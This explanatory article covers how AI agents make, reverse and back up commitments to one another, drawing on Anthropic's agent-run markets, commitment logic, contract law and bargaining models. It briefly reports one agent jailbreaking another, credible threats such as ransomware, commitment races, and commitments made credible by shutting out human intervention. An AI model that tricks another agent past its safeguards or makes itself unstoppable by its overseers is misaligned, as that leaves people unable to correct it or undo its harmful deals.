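# Reversible commitments and fallback safeguards in agreements between AI agents

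## How AI agents bind themselves to one another

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out actions for a person or a company. It might book a flight, order stock or write and run software. Agents increasingly make deals with other agents, and in most deals one side has to act first, relying on the other's promise. Researchers who study systems of many agents call such a promise a commitment, which is one agent's obligation to another to do a stated thing once a stated condition holds.

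Some of these promises turn out badly. An agent may misread what its owner wanted, or promise the same truck to two customers. Designers of agreements between agents can prepare by making a commitment reversible, so that the parties can end, change or undo it by a known procedure and at a bounded cost. They can also add a fallback term, which states what happens if the main terms fail. Both devices act on an existing promise, so this section starts with how one agent becomes bound to another.

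### Deals that agents already make

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week classified market for employees in its San Francisco office, in which its Claude models did all the buying and selling. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 people took part. Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and used the answers as instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, negotiated in ordinary English and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

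This market did little to bind participants to their deals, and it had little need to. Anthropic gave each person a $100 budget, paid afterwards as a gift card adjusted for what their agent had earned or spent, so sellers didn't have to worry about whether buyers could pay. Delivery depended on colleagues bringing the goods. But one participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, and the rules gave him no chance to stop the purchase. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world, and that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

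A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to a market to trade it for one they would like better. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat, which is fair, but the agents still got about four in ten comparisons wrong. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners.

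The French technology site Clubic puts the number of participants at 201 and reports that half the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book. The gentler agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a score built from Claude's own rankings, ruthlessness added only 0.02 points, while running on Anthropic's larger Opus model instead of its smaller Haiku added 0.12. There was a similar gap in the first market, where an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. People who cannot tell that they got a bad deal will not use a right to withdraw from it.

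### The parts of a commitment

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation between three agents and a condition, C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x makes the promise, and the creditor y receives it. The context group G is the wider body whose norms apply to the deal and which settles disputes about it. The discharge condition p is what has to come true. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), a later set of lecture slides, uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). This form adds a trigger, so the debtor owes the consequent once the antecedent holds.

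Take a bakery whose agent arranges a delivery of flour with a carrier's agent. With a deadline added, the carrier's promise has these parts:

| Part | In the delivery deal |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The carrier's agent |
| Creditor | The bakery's agent |
| Condition | The bakery's agent pays $300 by 6 p.m. on Wednesday |
| Action | The carrier gets a pallet of flour to the bakery's loading dock |
| Time window | Friday, 8 a.m. to noon |
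| Power of release | The bakery's agent, or the freight marketplace where the two agents met |

Until the money arrives, the commitment is active but conditional. Payment "detaches" it, in Singh's term, and the carrier's agent then owes delivery unconditionally. Delivery satisfies the commitment, and failure to deliver violates it. If neither the payment nor the flour arrives, the commitment expires and nobody is at fault. The bakery's agent has promised nothing on these terms, since it can let Wednesday pass without paying. To bind the bakery, its agent must make a second commitment to the carrier's agent, for example to pay $300 once the carrier reserves a truck.

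The time window lets both agents detect a violation. Singh left time out of the 1999 definition for simplicity, and in the slides a violation means that the debtor never performs, which no one can observe at any given moment. With a deadline of noon on Friday, both agents can tell at 12:01 that the carrier has failed.

The wording of the action matters too. Singh holds that whether a debtor has kept a commitment depends on the facts, whatever anyone believes, unless the commitment itself mentions beliefs. In his example, promising to make the sky green differs from promising to make it look green to the creditor. In the flour deal, "the pallet is on the dock" and "the bakery has confirmed that the pallet is on the dock" are different promises. Under the second, the bakery could keep the carrier bound by staying silent.

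The creditor or the context group can release the debtor from a commitment, and this release counts as neither success nor failure. Singh distinguishes release from cancellation, which the debtor does under whatever policy the group has set. He starts by assuming that commitments are generally revocable and that the clauses for revoking them matter as much as the conditions for satisfying them.

An agent's private plans do not bind it to other agents. In *Commitments for MAS*, Singh recalls distinguishing an agent's "psychological" commitment to its own course of action, then the standard notion in AI, from the "social" commitment that a debtor owes to a creditor. A carrier's agent that only plans to drive past the bakery on Friday can drop the plan without wronging anyone.

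### Why the other side should believe it

An agent can owe delivery in Singh's sense even if nothing backs its promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment more strictly. Under its definition, an actor commits when it makes itself unable to go back on a course of action, or worse off if it does. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through.

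The penalty needed to keep an agent to its word depends on its alternatives. An agent's outside option is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. Suppose the carrier could otherwise haul another load on Friday for $240, and the bakery's next-cheapest carrier charges $360. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, and $300 gives each of them $60 more than its outside option. Now suppose that on Thursday, after the bakery has paid the $300, a stranger offers the carrier $450 for the same Friday slot. Even after refunding the bakery, the carrier would make $150 more by breaking its word. A deposit of more than $150, forfeited if the carrier fails to deliver, removes that incentive, as does any other loss of the same size.

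Self-executing code is one way to ensure that the deposit is at risk. A program holds the money and pays it to the bakery at noon on Friday unless a delivery record arrives first, and neither agent can stop it. The program can't deliver the flour, however, and it relies on the delivery record being accurate. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, include devices for enforcing commitments among the shared technical systems that agents will need. They expect these devices to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Software may also be able to make promises that people can't. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that credibly commits to erasing private information after seeing it, whereas people can't forget at will.

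Reputation works only if the agent has a lasting identity. A carrier that can delete its agent and start a new one loses little by cheating, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues favour unique identifiers for agents. Courts need an identity too, because an AI agent is not a legal entity and the bakery has to find the person or company behind it. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to that person or company, which gives an injured party someone to pursue and could provide evidence that the agent entered a contract on their behalf. Clubic, relaying a *Financial Times* report, describes a related idea that Anthropic has studied, in which the user signs a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

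Software agents could in principle go further and show each other their instructions. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä notes that early discussions of AI safety often assumed agents would read each other's source code or let a trusted third party check it, but she doubts it will be so easy. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself readable. She considers two alternatives. One is an arbitrator with far more computing power than the agents it checks, which would be expensive. The other is a chain of trust, in which two agents that cannot read each other rely on a third that both trust. Hammond and colleagues suggest running the other agent's code many times on test cases, but they too say that mutual transparency has yet to find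 practical applications.

In the book exchange, the underlying model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. An agent that reads only its counterpart's instructions may therefore learn less about how the counterpart will negotiate than it would from knowing which model it runs on.

### When both sides are firm

A conditional commitment is one whose content depends on what the other agent does or has committed to, such as the carrier's promise to deliver once the bakery pays. Agents that can read each other's code could make much stronger conditional commitments. For example, each could submit a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise refuse". If one agent altered its program to cheat, the texts would no longer match and the other program would refuse to cooperate. Game theorists call a stable pair of such programs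 a program equilibrium, and Leskelä cites later work that extends the idea to a wider range of conditional commitments.

Unconditional commitments carry no such adjustment, and two of them can collide. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. The payoffs here are illustrative, with driver A's first in each cell:

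| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A does better by going straight if B swerves, and by swerving if B goes straight. So A wants to convince B that A cannot swerve. One way, which Leskelä mentions, is for A to throw the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B then gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so B swerves. But this works only if B still has a steering wheel. If both drivers throw theirs out at the same moment, both commitments are credible, but neither driver can swerve and each loses 10.

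Suppose A cannot see whether B has already thrown out its steering wheel. A assigns probability q to B having done so, and expects B to swerve otherwise. A's expected payoff is then (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q if it throws out its own wheel and −q if it swerves, so throwing out the wheel is better only when q is below one in ten.

The bakery and the carrier can get into the same position over price. The bakery's agent might bind itself never to pay more than $260, and the carrier's agent never to accept less than $340. If only one of them does this and the other gives way, the firm side gains $100 over its outside option and the flexible side gains $20, compared with $60 each at a price of $300. If both do it, they can't agree on a price. The bakery pays $360 elsewhere, the carrier hauls its $240 load instead, and they miss out on a combined gain of $120.

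Standing firm is worth more risk here than in the car game. It is the better choice until the chance that the other side is already firm reaches two in three, because if both stand firm, an agent ends up only $20 worse off than if it had given way. Agents haggling over modest sums therefore have good reason to be stubborn, and some deals that would benefit both sides will fail. Since the first to commit has the advantage, agents may also hurry to commit before they know enough, a problem Hammond and colleagues call a "commitment race".

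### Commitment as a dual-use power

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it makes agents' threats believable as well as their promises. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The scheme works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the files after payment.

Ordinary bargaining has a milder version of the problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the concern that assistants that can commit credibly are more likely to get their way for their users, potentially at other people's expense. For example, when the carrier gives in to the $260 ceiling, the two sides still have $120 to share, but $40 of it moves from the carrier to the bakery.

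A binding commitment can also remove recourse, meaning any way to stop or correct the commitment if it goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation credible, but once triggered, there would have been little chance to call it off. They also cite an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. That case fits the argument less well, because the operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

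These examples come from war and crime, and none involves language-model agents making deals. Agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread when Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025. However, the reasoning depends only on the payoffs of a game like chicken, not on such cases. A commitment power generally strengthens the agent that has it if used carefully, so owners will want their agents to have one regardless of how it affects everyone else. Careless use can hurt the owner. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose open-ended offer of unlimited shrimp has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

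Human oversight is the hardest part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision entirely to an AI agent. They recommend limiting the kinds of commitments agents may make and researching agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

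## What reversible and fallback mean in an agreement

The terms "reversible" and "fallback" are equally imprecise. "Reversible" can refer to renegotiation or to several other ways out of a promise. A bakery told only that its flour deal is reversible doesn't know whether the carrier can withdraw on Friday morning, or whether the bakery would get its $300 back.

### Six ways out of a promise

| Way out | Who triggers it | Until when | Cost of using it | What the other side receives |
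|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody; the condition can no longer come true | The condition's deadline | None | Nothing |
| Release | The creditor or the context group | Any time before performance | The creditor gives up what it was owed | The debtor's freedom from the promise |
| Withdrawal | The debtor | Until the condition holds, or later if the terms allow | Nothing, a notice period or an agreed sum | Notice, and the sum if there is one |
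| Cancellation on a stated event | The event | Until performance | Whatever the clause sets, often nothing | Usually the return of what it has paid |
| Renegotiation | Either side proposes, both must accept | Any time, even after a failure | Whatever the proposer concedes | New terms |
| Undoing a performed action | Whoever the terms or the law name | While return or repair is still possible | Handing back what one received, plus expenses | Its goods or money back, or a payment instead |

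Whether withdrawal counts as a breach depends on timing. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith) models a commitment as a set of states with rules for moving between them. If the debtor cancels before the condition holds, the commitment is terminated, as it would be after a release, but cancelling afterwards violates it. So the carrier's agent can back out on Wednesday afternoon without fault, but backing out after the $300 arrives is a breach unless the deal includes a right to withdraw.

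That right can be broad or narrow. An earlier version of Singh's definition gave every commitment a cancellation clause, which made the commitment irrevocable if set to "false" and let the debtor cancel it at will if set to "true". Singh thought most interesting cases lay in between, such as a clause that allows one commitment to be cancelled only if another is cancelled too. Under such a clause, the carrier could cancel the delivery only by also cancelling the bakery's duty to pay.

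Contract law has rules for most of these exits. The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (UNIDROIT, 2016), published by an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, let either party end an open-ended contract by giving reasonable notice. The rules address people and companies, but they settle details that the agent models leave out. In Singh's model, for example, the creditor can release the debtor without the debtor's agreement. UNIDROIT's rules require that agreement, but they treat a debtor as having accepted a free release unless it promptly rejects it.

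The rules also limit cancellation on a stated event. A party that causes the event in bad faith can't rely on it, so a carrier whose deal ends if its truck breaks down can't escape the deal by disabling the truck. A party can demand renegotiation only for hardship, which means that unforeseen events outside its control have fundamentally upset the balance of the contract and it had not accepted that risk. A stranger's offer of $450 for the Friday slot would be very unlikely to qualify. Asking to renegotiate doesn't suspend the duty to perform, so the carrier has to keep driving in the meantime.

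Undoing reverses what an agent has already done, while the other exits change what it still owes. When a party avoids a contract, for fraud for instance, UNIDROIT treats the contract as if it had never existed. Each side can reclaim what it supplied if it returns what it received, or pays for anything it can't return. When a party instead ends a long-running contract, Trans-Lex's *No. VI.2*, part of a University of Cologne collection of commercial law principles, allows restitution only for the period after termination if the contract is divisible. If a bakery has a one-year contract for weekly flour deliveries and ends it in June, it doesn't have to make restitution for the flour it used in March.

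One clause can combine several exits. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the transaction is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent "jailbroke" the other (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). This clause undoes a completed action after a stated event, the monitor's finding, which neither agent controls.

### Why reversibility comes in degrees

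Research on automated planning at first called an action reversible if some sequence of further actions could restore the starting state. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking risky agent actions, traces how later work replaced this yes-or-no test with degrees of reversibility. Cost is one reason for using degrees. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can make up for it or if doing so would be prohibitively expensive, so whether an action is reversible may depend on how much the owner can afford.

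*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a bounded cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's side can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 software tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are judgement calls. When Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 and were more pessimistic for 67.

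The timing of a withdrawal matters because the other side's alternatives get worse over time. If the carrier pulls out on Wednesday evening, the bakery pays its next-cheapest carrier $360 and is $60 worse off than under the deal. By eleven on Friday morning, there may be no truck left to hire.

Other people's actions also make a reversal harder. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the other person's work. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work, and it left the file unchanged when both edits fell on the same line. A database test had the same problem. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later, even though the database then looked as it had at the start.

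UNIDROIT's rules protect reliance in a similar way. Suppose the flour contract gives a hotel waiting for Saturday's rolls its own right to the delivery. The bakery and the carrier can revoke that right only until the hotel accepts it or reasonably relies on it. Without that right, the hotel has no say in whether they cancel the delivery, even though it would lose its rolls.

A party can also lose the right to withdraw once the other party relies on the contract. If one party makes a serious mistake that the other did not share or cause and could not have been expected to notice, it can avoid the contract only until the other party has reasonably acted in reliance on it. The Anthropic employee whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned might have had a case under this rule, but only until the seller had relied on the sale, for example by spending the money on a replacement.

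### When partners may give up a shared goal

When two agents work towards the same result, each also needs to know whether the other is still trying. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate without being a team. The earlier *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the convoy to work out when a partner may quit. Driver A leads driver B towards B's home, and each intends to do its part as long as the other does. If A realises that it doesn't know the way, nothing in this arrangement stops A from speeding off. Even if A is polite, B may see A take an odd turn, wrongly conclude that A has given up, and make other plans.

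Their solution is a joint commitment to a result p for a reason q. The agents mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. Mutual belief means that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that p has come true, that it never will, or that q no longer holds. An agent that privately discovers that p is done or impossible stops pursuing p but takes on the goal of making this mutually known. Suspecting that the other has quit does not end the commitment. Levesque and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of ending the commitment whenever mutual belief lapses, since any doubt about a partner would then dissolve it.

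Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, argue that rules of this kind give an agent too little guidance. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Singh who defined commitments.) If an agent may quit once its part becomes unachievable, it is unclear whether it must avoid every action that risks making it so, even when all its options carry some risk. If it may also quit once the goal no longer seems worthwhile, it is unclear whether it can desert a partner for a slightly better offer. The 1990 definition partly addresses the second objection, because both agents have to believe that q no longer holds. But if q is "A still wants this", A can end the commitment by saying that it has changed its mind.

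Durfee and Singh propose that agents promise probabilities instead. In their example, an agent can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. If the agent promises only 0.5, the human operator starts the same analysis herself as a backup. The agent keeps its promise if it follows a plan that can be expected to meet the stated probability, even if the plan then fails through bad luck. This is fairer to the debtor than judging by results, but harder for the creditor to police, because the operator sees only that no analysis arrived, and one failure is weak evidence that the agent broke a 95% promise.

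Another approach, which Durfee and Singh credit to Jennings among others, pairs a commitment with a convention, which is a rule for what an agent does when it may be unable to keep its word. The convention requires the agent to at least tell the agents that depend on it. Because this rule is separate from the promise, the parties can adjust it. The carrier might have to report any delay over ten minutes to the bakery, which can't bake without flour, but tell the marketplace only at the end of the day. UNIDROIT imposes a comparable duty on a party that can't perform because of an outside obstacle, and makes that party liable for losses if its notice doesn't arrive in reasonable time, even if it was sent.

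All of this assumes that messages can get through. Levesque and colleagues set aside cases where communication is impossible, but note that q could include an expiry date, after which the commitment lapses regardless of what has happened to p.

### Four things called a fallback

People might call any of four different actions a fallback. Suppose the bakery has no flour at noon on Friday. It could call the carrier that quoted $360, collect the deposit that the first carrier has forfeited, or accept the first carrier's offer to bring the pallet by van at three o'clock. Meanwhile, the missing self-driving truck has lost its data connection and parked in a lay-by, which is the fourth action.

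The $360 carrier was the bakery's outside option before the deal, and the bakery needs no clause to call it. The deposit is a default outcome within the deal, and it takes effect without further bargaining. The law also supplies defaults. If the parties never fixed a price, they are presumed under UNIDROIT's rules to have meant the price generally charged for comparable work in the trade when they made the contract.

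The van is a substitute performance, meant to achieve the deal's original purpose. UNIDROIT lets a party that has failed to perform fix the failure at its own expense, as long as it promptly says how and when it will do so, the remedy is appropriate, and the other side has no legitimate reason to refuse. The bakery may withhold its own performance in the meantime and can still claim damages for the delay.

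The parked truck is in a safe state, a condition that an agent enters by itself when it can no longer get instructions. A purchasing agent's safe state might be to place no new orders and leave its money where it is. The agent's owner usually chooses this state to prevent accidents or unauthorised spending, and the other party may never have agreed to it. Entering a safe state can therefore breach the deal, as it does for the truck.

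### Hard cases

Suppose the bakery's agent shows the carrier its sales forecast during negotiations, and the deal then falls through. Both sides can drop every promise about flour, but the carrier still knows the forecast. Waghmare and Sufi class intentional disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message. Under UNIDROIT's rule, a party that receives confidential information in negotiations has a continuing duty not to disclose or misuse it, whether or not a contract follows, and compensation for a breach may reflect what that party gained. An AI agent that could provably erase what it had seen would help, but only if it had not already passed the forecast on or used it to set a price. An "undo" button is misleading in such a case. *Task-State Governance* (2026) instead proposes a supervision interface that marks the effects it can't reverse before the user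 confirms a rollback.

A refund for a missed delivery reverses only the payment. If the bakery gets its $300 back but has to pay $450 for a last-minute truck, it is $150 worse off than if the carrier had delivered. It is also $90 worse off than if it had never dealt with this carrier. It could have hired the other one for $360 on Wednesday, but it relied on the promise and let that option lapse.

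Threats fit the classification badly. The carrier's agent might threaten to stop serving the bakery unless it pays $340 a pallet. If the bakery could release the carrier from this threat, it would, so the threat would be empty. Suppose the bakery instead protects itself by signing a year's contract with a rival, and the carrier then withdraws the threat. The carrier loses nothing by withdrawing, but the bakery still has the contract. Even if the threat was grave enough to justify avoiding a contract, UNIDROIT's rules would hold the bakery to this one if the rival had no reason to know of the threat and had already reasonably acted on the deal, perhaps by buying a truck. Two states whose agents exchange military threats would face the same problem, since withdrawing a threat doesn't dismantle the weapons the other side built in response.

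A fallback can also be worse than breach for either party. Suppose the terms require the carrier to send the flour by air for $2,000 if its truck fails. The bakery pays only $300, so the carrier loses $1,700 by complying. If it refunds the bakery instead, it loses only its $200 deposit, so it will prefer to breach. A court might not help the bakery, because UNIDROIT's right to demand performance doesn't cover performance that is unreasonably expensive or that the creditor can reasonably get elsewhere. The creditor can also be the one worse off. If the terms count any pallet of flour as full performance, the carrier can deliver cake flour to a bread bakery, which would prefer the refund and the deposit.

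## Does a right to withdraw weaken a commitment?

A right to withdraw weakens the carrier's promise in the sense that the bakery can rely on the delivery a little less, since the carrier can leave the flour deal without breaching it. But the deal isn't necessarily worse. The bakery may prefer a promise with an exit at $270 to a firm one at $300, and some carriers wouldn't promise anything without an exit.

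### The case for a way out

Agents commit to deals before they know enough to judge them reliably. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that a deal's value can change after both sides agree. Equipment fails, a third party makes a better offer, or an agent finishes a calculation it had only approximated when it bid. Agents built on language models may also misunderstand their owners, as they often did in Anthropic's book exchange.

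The contract could in principle list every such event and its consequences, but Sandholm and Lesser doubt that this works for automated agents. Owners often don't know what might happen, and programming in what they do know is slow and error-prone. Ten events that may or may not happen also produce 1,024 possible combinations, and the deal may have a different value in each. Some events are visible to only one side. If the carrier may cancel when its truck breaks down, and nobody else can inspect the truck, the carrier has a reason to report a breakdown whenever it wants to cancel for some other reason. A general right to withdraw avoids these difficulties because an agent can leave without giving or proving a reason.

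A right to withdraw is worth most when something changes. Suppose that on Wednesday the carrier's agent sees a one-in-five chance that a stranger will offer $450 for its Friday slot. If it binds itself to the bakery, it earns $300. If it turns the bakery down and waits, it averages $282, because it earns $450 one time in five and otherwise hauls the $240 load. But if it can promise now and withdraw free of charge on Thursday, it averages $330. That is $30 more than the best it could do by making a final decision on Wednesday, and economists call this difference the option value of keeping a choice open.

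If a replacement truck costs $400 on Thursday, each withdrawal costs the bakery $100 and earns the carrier $150. The two can share the net gain by lowering the price to $270. The carrier then averages $306 and the bakery pays an average of $296, so both do better than with a firm promise at $300. If the replacement costs $500, however, each withdrawal costs the bakery $50 more than it earns the carrier. The carrier will still withdraw because it doesn't bear the bakery's loss, so no price makes free withdrawal better for both than a firm promise.

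The case for reversibility holds when the agent that leaves gains more than the other side loses, but an agent that can leave for free has no reason to check whether this is true. Sandholm and Lesser propose charging the agent a penalty for leaving, which the contract fixes in advance.

### When more freedom hurts

A single decision-maker never loses, on average, by learning more before it acts, since it can ignore what it learns. Sandholm and Lesser show that this can fail once a second agent learns more too. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players in separate rooms each press a button to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first:

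| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1 each, for a total of 2. Without labels on the buttons, neither player can tell which is which, so both press at random. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and the expected total rises to 4.5.

No one in this example makes a promise or withdraws from one, so it only disproves the general principle that more flexibility never hurts. But we can use the same payoffs to test a right to withdraw. If the players could bind themselves to cooperate, they would get 6 between them. If each could promise to cooperate and then withdraw without penalty, both would withdraw and defect, and the total would fall back to 2.

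A free exit can also do harm even if no one uses it. Suppose the bakery has turned down the $360 carrier and promised rolls to a hotel, and by Friday morning the only other truck costs $450. The first carrier can now threaten to leave unless the bakery pays another $140, and the bakery's best response is to pay. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side has to spend or give something up first, and the other then uses that to demand better terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of paying a builder for a house that won't be ready for over a year. A bakery that sees the problem coming might keep a second carrier on standby or turn the hotel away, and either precaution costs it money even if the first carrier is honest.

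### Why a negotiator may want no way out

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice, as a driver in the game of chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel. Muthoo's book chapter *Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes Schelling's example of union officials who want $2 and expect the management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they stir up the members' determination to get the full amount, which gives the officials a lot to lose if they come back with less. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the similar example of a government that makes public statements before trade talks so that voters will permit few concessions. Muthoo's general principle is that having a lot to lose by backing down looks like a weakness but strengthens a negotiator's position.

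Locking in a demand can backfire when both sides do it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that contest a resource, each able to lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before either finds out. Each could instead commit to drop its demand on seeing that the other's is incompatible, but DiGiovanni objects that a rival who knows about this escape clause can exploit it by demanding a lot and waiting for the other to back down. Each system may therefore decide to keep its demand unconditional.

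As an illustration, suppose that two flexible agents split 100 units of the resource evenly, that a firm agent gets 60 against a flexible one, and that a clash between two firm agents leaves both with nothing. A rival that can see the escape clause gains by being firm, so the agent with the clause should expect 40. That is 20 less than it would get as the only firm party, but 40 more than it would get from a clash. DiGiovanni proposes looking for safe Pareto improvements, which would make clashes less harmful without changing what either side demands.

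Another possibility is to make commitments binding only if every agent commits. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained software agents under such a rule in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. Each agent announces what it proposes to do, sees the other proposals and then decides whether to commit. If any agent declines, all are free to act as they like. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player still gains by defecting. Under the all-or-nothing rule, mutual cooperation becomes stable. The rule would also stop two 60% demands from becoming binding, but the agents would still have to find a split they could both accept.

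### What the bargaining models find

Several economists have modelled negotiators who can back down from a demand at some cost. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model is the starting point, and Dutta (2011) restates it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Two bargainers choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If their demands clash, each decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. Each side learns its own cost of backing down only after making its demand, and never learns the other's. To make the problem solvable, Crawford assumed that the cost was either zero or too high for backing down ever to be worthwhile.

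Crawford found, perhaps surprisingly, that every stable outcome carries some risk of breakdown when backing down is sufficiently likely to be easy. There are typically stable outcomes with no breakdown when backing down is likely to be hard.

Dutta's simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of finding itself unable to back down. If B asks for half, A can ask for 60% and expect to get 52.8% on average, because a deadlock is unlikely and A's higher demand pulls any compromise its way. An even split is therefore unstable. In one stable outcome both sides demand 60%, with these results:

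| What happens after the demands clash | Chance | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can back down | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Only A can back down | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Only B can back down | 16% | 60% | 40% |
| Both can back down | 64% | 50% | 50% |

Each side gets 48% on average, so both would do better if they could agree to ask for half. But firmer commitments don't guarantee a better result. If each side has a 90% chance of being unable to back down, an even split is stable, because asking for more would probably end in deadlock. It is also stable for both sides to demand 95%, in which case the talks fail 81% of the time.

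The effect of a right to withdraw depends largely on uncertainty about the cost of backing down. In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, each side stakes a claim that it can later revoke at a cost, and a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, helps determine the payoffs. Under certain assumptions about those costs, the model has only one stable outcome, and a bargainer's share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, conclude from models of this type that if both sides know the costs, and backing down is a choice rather than a matter of luck, commitment typically affects who gets what but doesn't cause negotiations to break down.

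Commitments that nobody can revoke lead to worse outcomes. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), making such a commitment slightly reduces a negotiator's payoff. In the only stable outcome that treats the two sides alike, they probably fail to agree. In the others, one side takes everything. In the pair's 2008 model, as Dutta describes it, each commitment holds with probability q, and a negotiator whose commitment fails has to give way. Both sides then demand as much as they can, and the talks collapse if both commitments hold, which happens with probability q². Dutta finds it hard to see what would force a negotiator to back down regardless of what the other side does. For AI agents, an owner who sometimes overrules the agent is at least one candidate.

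Dutta's paper, a preliminary draft, also shows how sensitive these results are. Breakdowns disappear if the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, is the same for both sides, and both sides learn its value with near precision before they choose. A greedy demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding, so it is more likely to provoke resistance. Time limits help in a different way. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random moments, and the two sides hold out until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms.

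For a designer, the practical difference is whether both sides can see the exit and take it into account, as in Muthoo's model, or can't be sure it will exist, as in Crawford's. An uncertain exit encourages overreaching. All of these models concern demands made before a deal, so they offer only indirect guidance on leaving a deal that both sides have accepted.

People behave less aggressively than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide €12. One player proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have held out for €10, but most committed to around half. By the later rounds, almost every pair in this version reached agreement, while rejections remained common in the version without commitments. A 2024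 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, tested exits more directly by letting responders choose both a minimum and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more to responders who had made backing down too expensive. This supports Schelling, although many responders still left themselves a way out.

### A test with language-model agents

Wyse and colleagues studied binding agreements between language-model agents in a game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares towards a goal in the far corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if they don't reach it.

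On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone, and on another 20 neither can. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help. In the main version of the game, the players can't swap chips. They can only promise to use their own chips for a later step by their partner, and they can break that promise when the step comes.

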